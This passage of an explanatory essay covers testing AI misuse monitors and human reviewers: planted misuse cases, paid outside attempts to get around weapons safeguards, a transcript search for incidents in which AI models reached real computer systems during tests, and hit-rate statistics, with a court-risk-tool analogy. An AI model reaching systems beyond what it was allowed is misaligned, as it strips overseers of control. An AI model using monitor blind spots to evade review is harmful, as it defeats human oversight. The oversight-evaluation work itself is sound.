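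Real test cases are scarce, so staff write conversations that contain misuse and add them to the live stream without telling the reviewers which they are. Because the company knows how many it planted, it can calculate the hit rate of the monitor alone and of the monitor and reviewer together.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a related plan to run the company's monitoring classifiers on outsiders' attempts to get around its safeguards against weapons misuse. The company pays up to $26,000 for methods that work reliably. This tests the monitor against skilled and motivated people, and would also test the reviewers if the flags went through the ordinary queue.

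Known incidents can serve the same purpose. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents in which its AI models had reached real computer systems during tests. The search found all four incidents the company already knew about. This result is encouraging, but a search that finds each incident only half the time would still find all four about one time in 16. An earlier search missed the fourth incident because it left out the transcripts containing it, so improving the monitor could not have prevented the miss.

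Planted cases are useful only if they resemble real misuse, and the nuclear classifier's false alarms show how live traffic can differ from what test designers imagine. Planted cases must also be rare, because reviewers who see many will come to expect misuse and lower their cutoffs. Small tests are imprecise. If the monitor and reviewer together catch 42 of 50 planted cases, their true hit rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. To detect a drop from 84% to 76%, a company would need several hundred planted cases under each arrangement.

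### Comparing monitor, reviewer and pair on the same cases

The most informative test scores the monitor, the reviewer and the pair on the same cases. For each case with a known answer, the company records the monitor's verdict, the judgment of a reviewer who can't see that verdict, and the judgment of another reviewer who can. It can then calculate all three d′ values, how much the monitor's and reviewers' errors overlap, and how much weight reviewers give the monitor's verdict.

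A court experiment shows how to do something similar with live decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues studied a tool that assesses the risk of releasing arrested people before trial. They randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the tool's recommendation.

Courts also miss some of their errors. A judge's mistake becomes visible when someone they release commits a crime, but nobody finds out when they detain someone who would have caused no trouble. Randomly choosing which cases include the recommendation solves part of this problem, because the cases with and without it should contain about the same proportion of harmless people. If the judge releases 20 more harmless people per 1,000 cases after seeing recommendations, the judge also wrongly detains about 20 fewer, even though nobody can say which detained people were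 harmless.

Comparing the judge with the tool alone is harder. When the tool favours release but the judge detains the person, nobody learns whether the tool was right, so the method gives only upper and lower limits for this comparison.

The recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. The tool alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendations. In the theory's terms, the judge was the better detector and the aid added little.

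The same method would work for misuse under open review. A company could hide the monitor's verdict from reviewers in a random half of cases. Suppose reviewers correctly identify 750 cases of misuse in the half with verdicts and 600 in the half without. Both halves should contain about the same amount of misuse, so the reviewers' hit rate is about 25% higher with the monitor's help. The company can estimate this difference without knowing how many cases the reviewers missed, but it would have to verify that the 750 and the 600 were misuse and count the false alarms in each half.

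In confirm-only review, a company could hide the monitor's verdict from reviewers only by mixing some unflagged cases into the queue. Reviewers would then have to judge each conversation on its own evidence, and their decisions on the unflagged cases would also give the company a sample of what the monitor misses.
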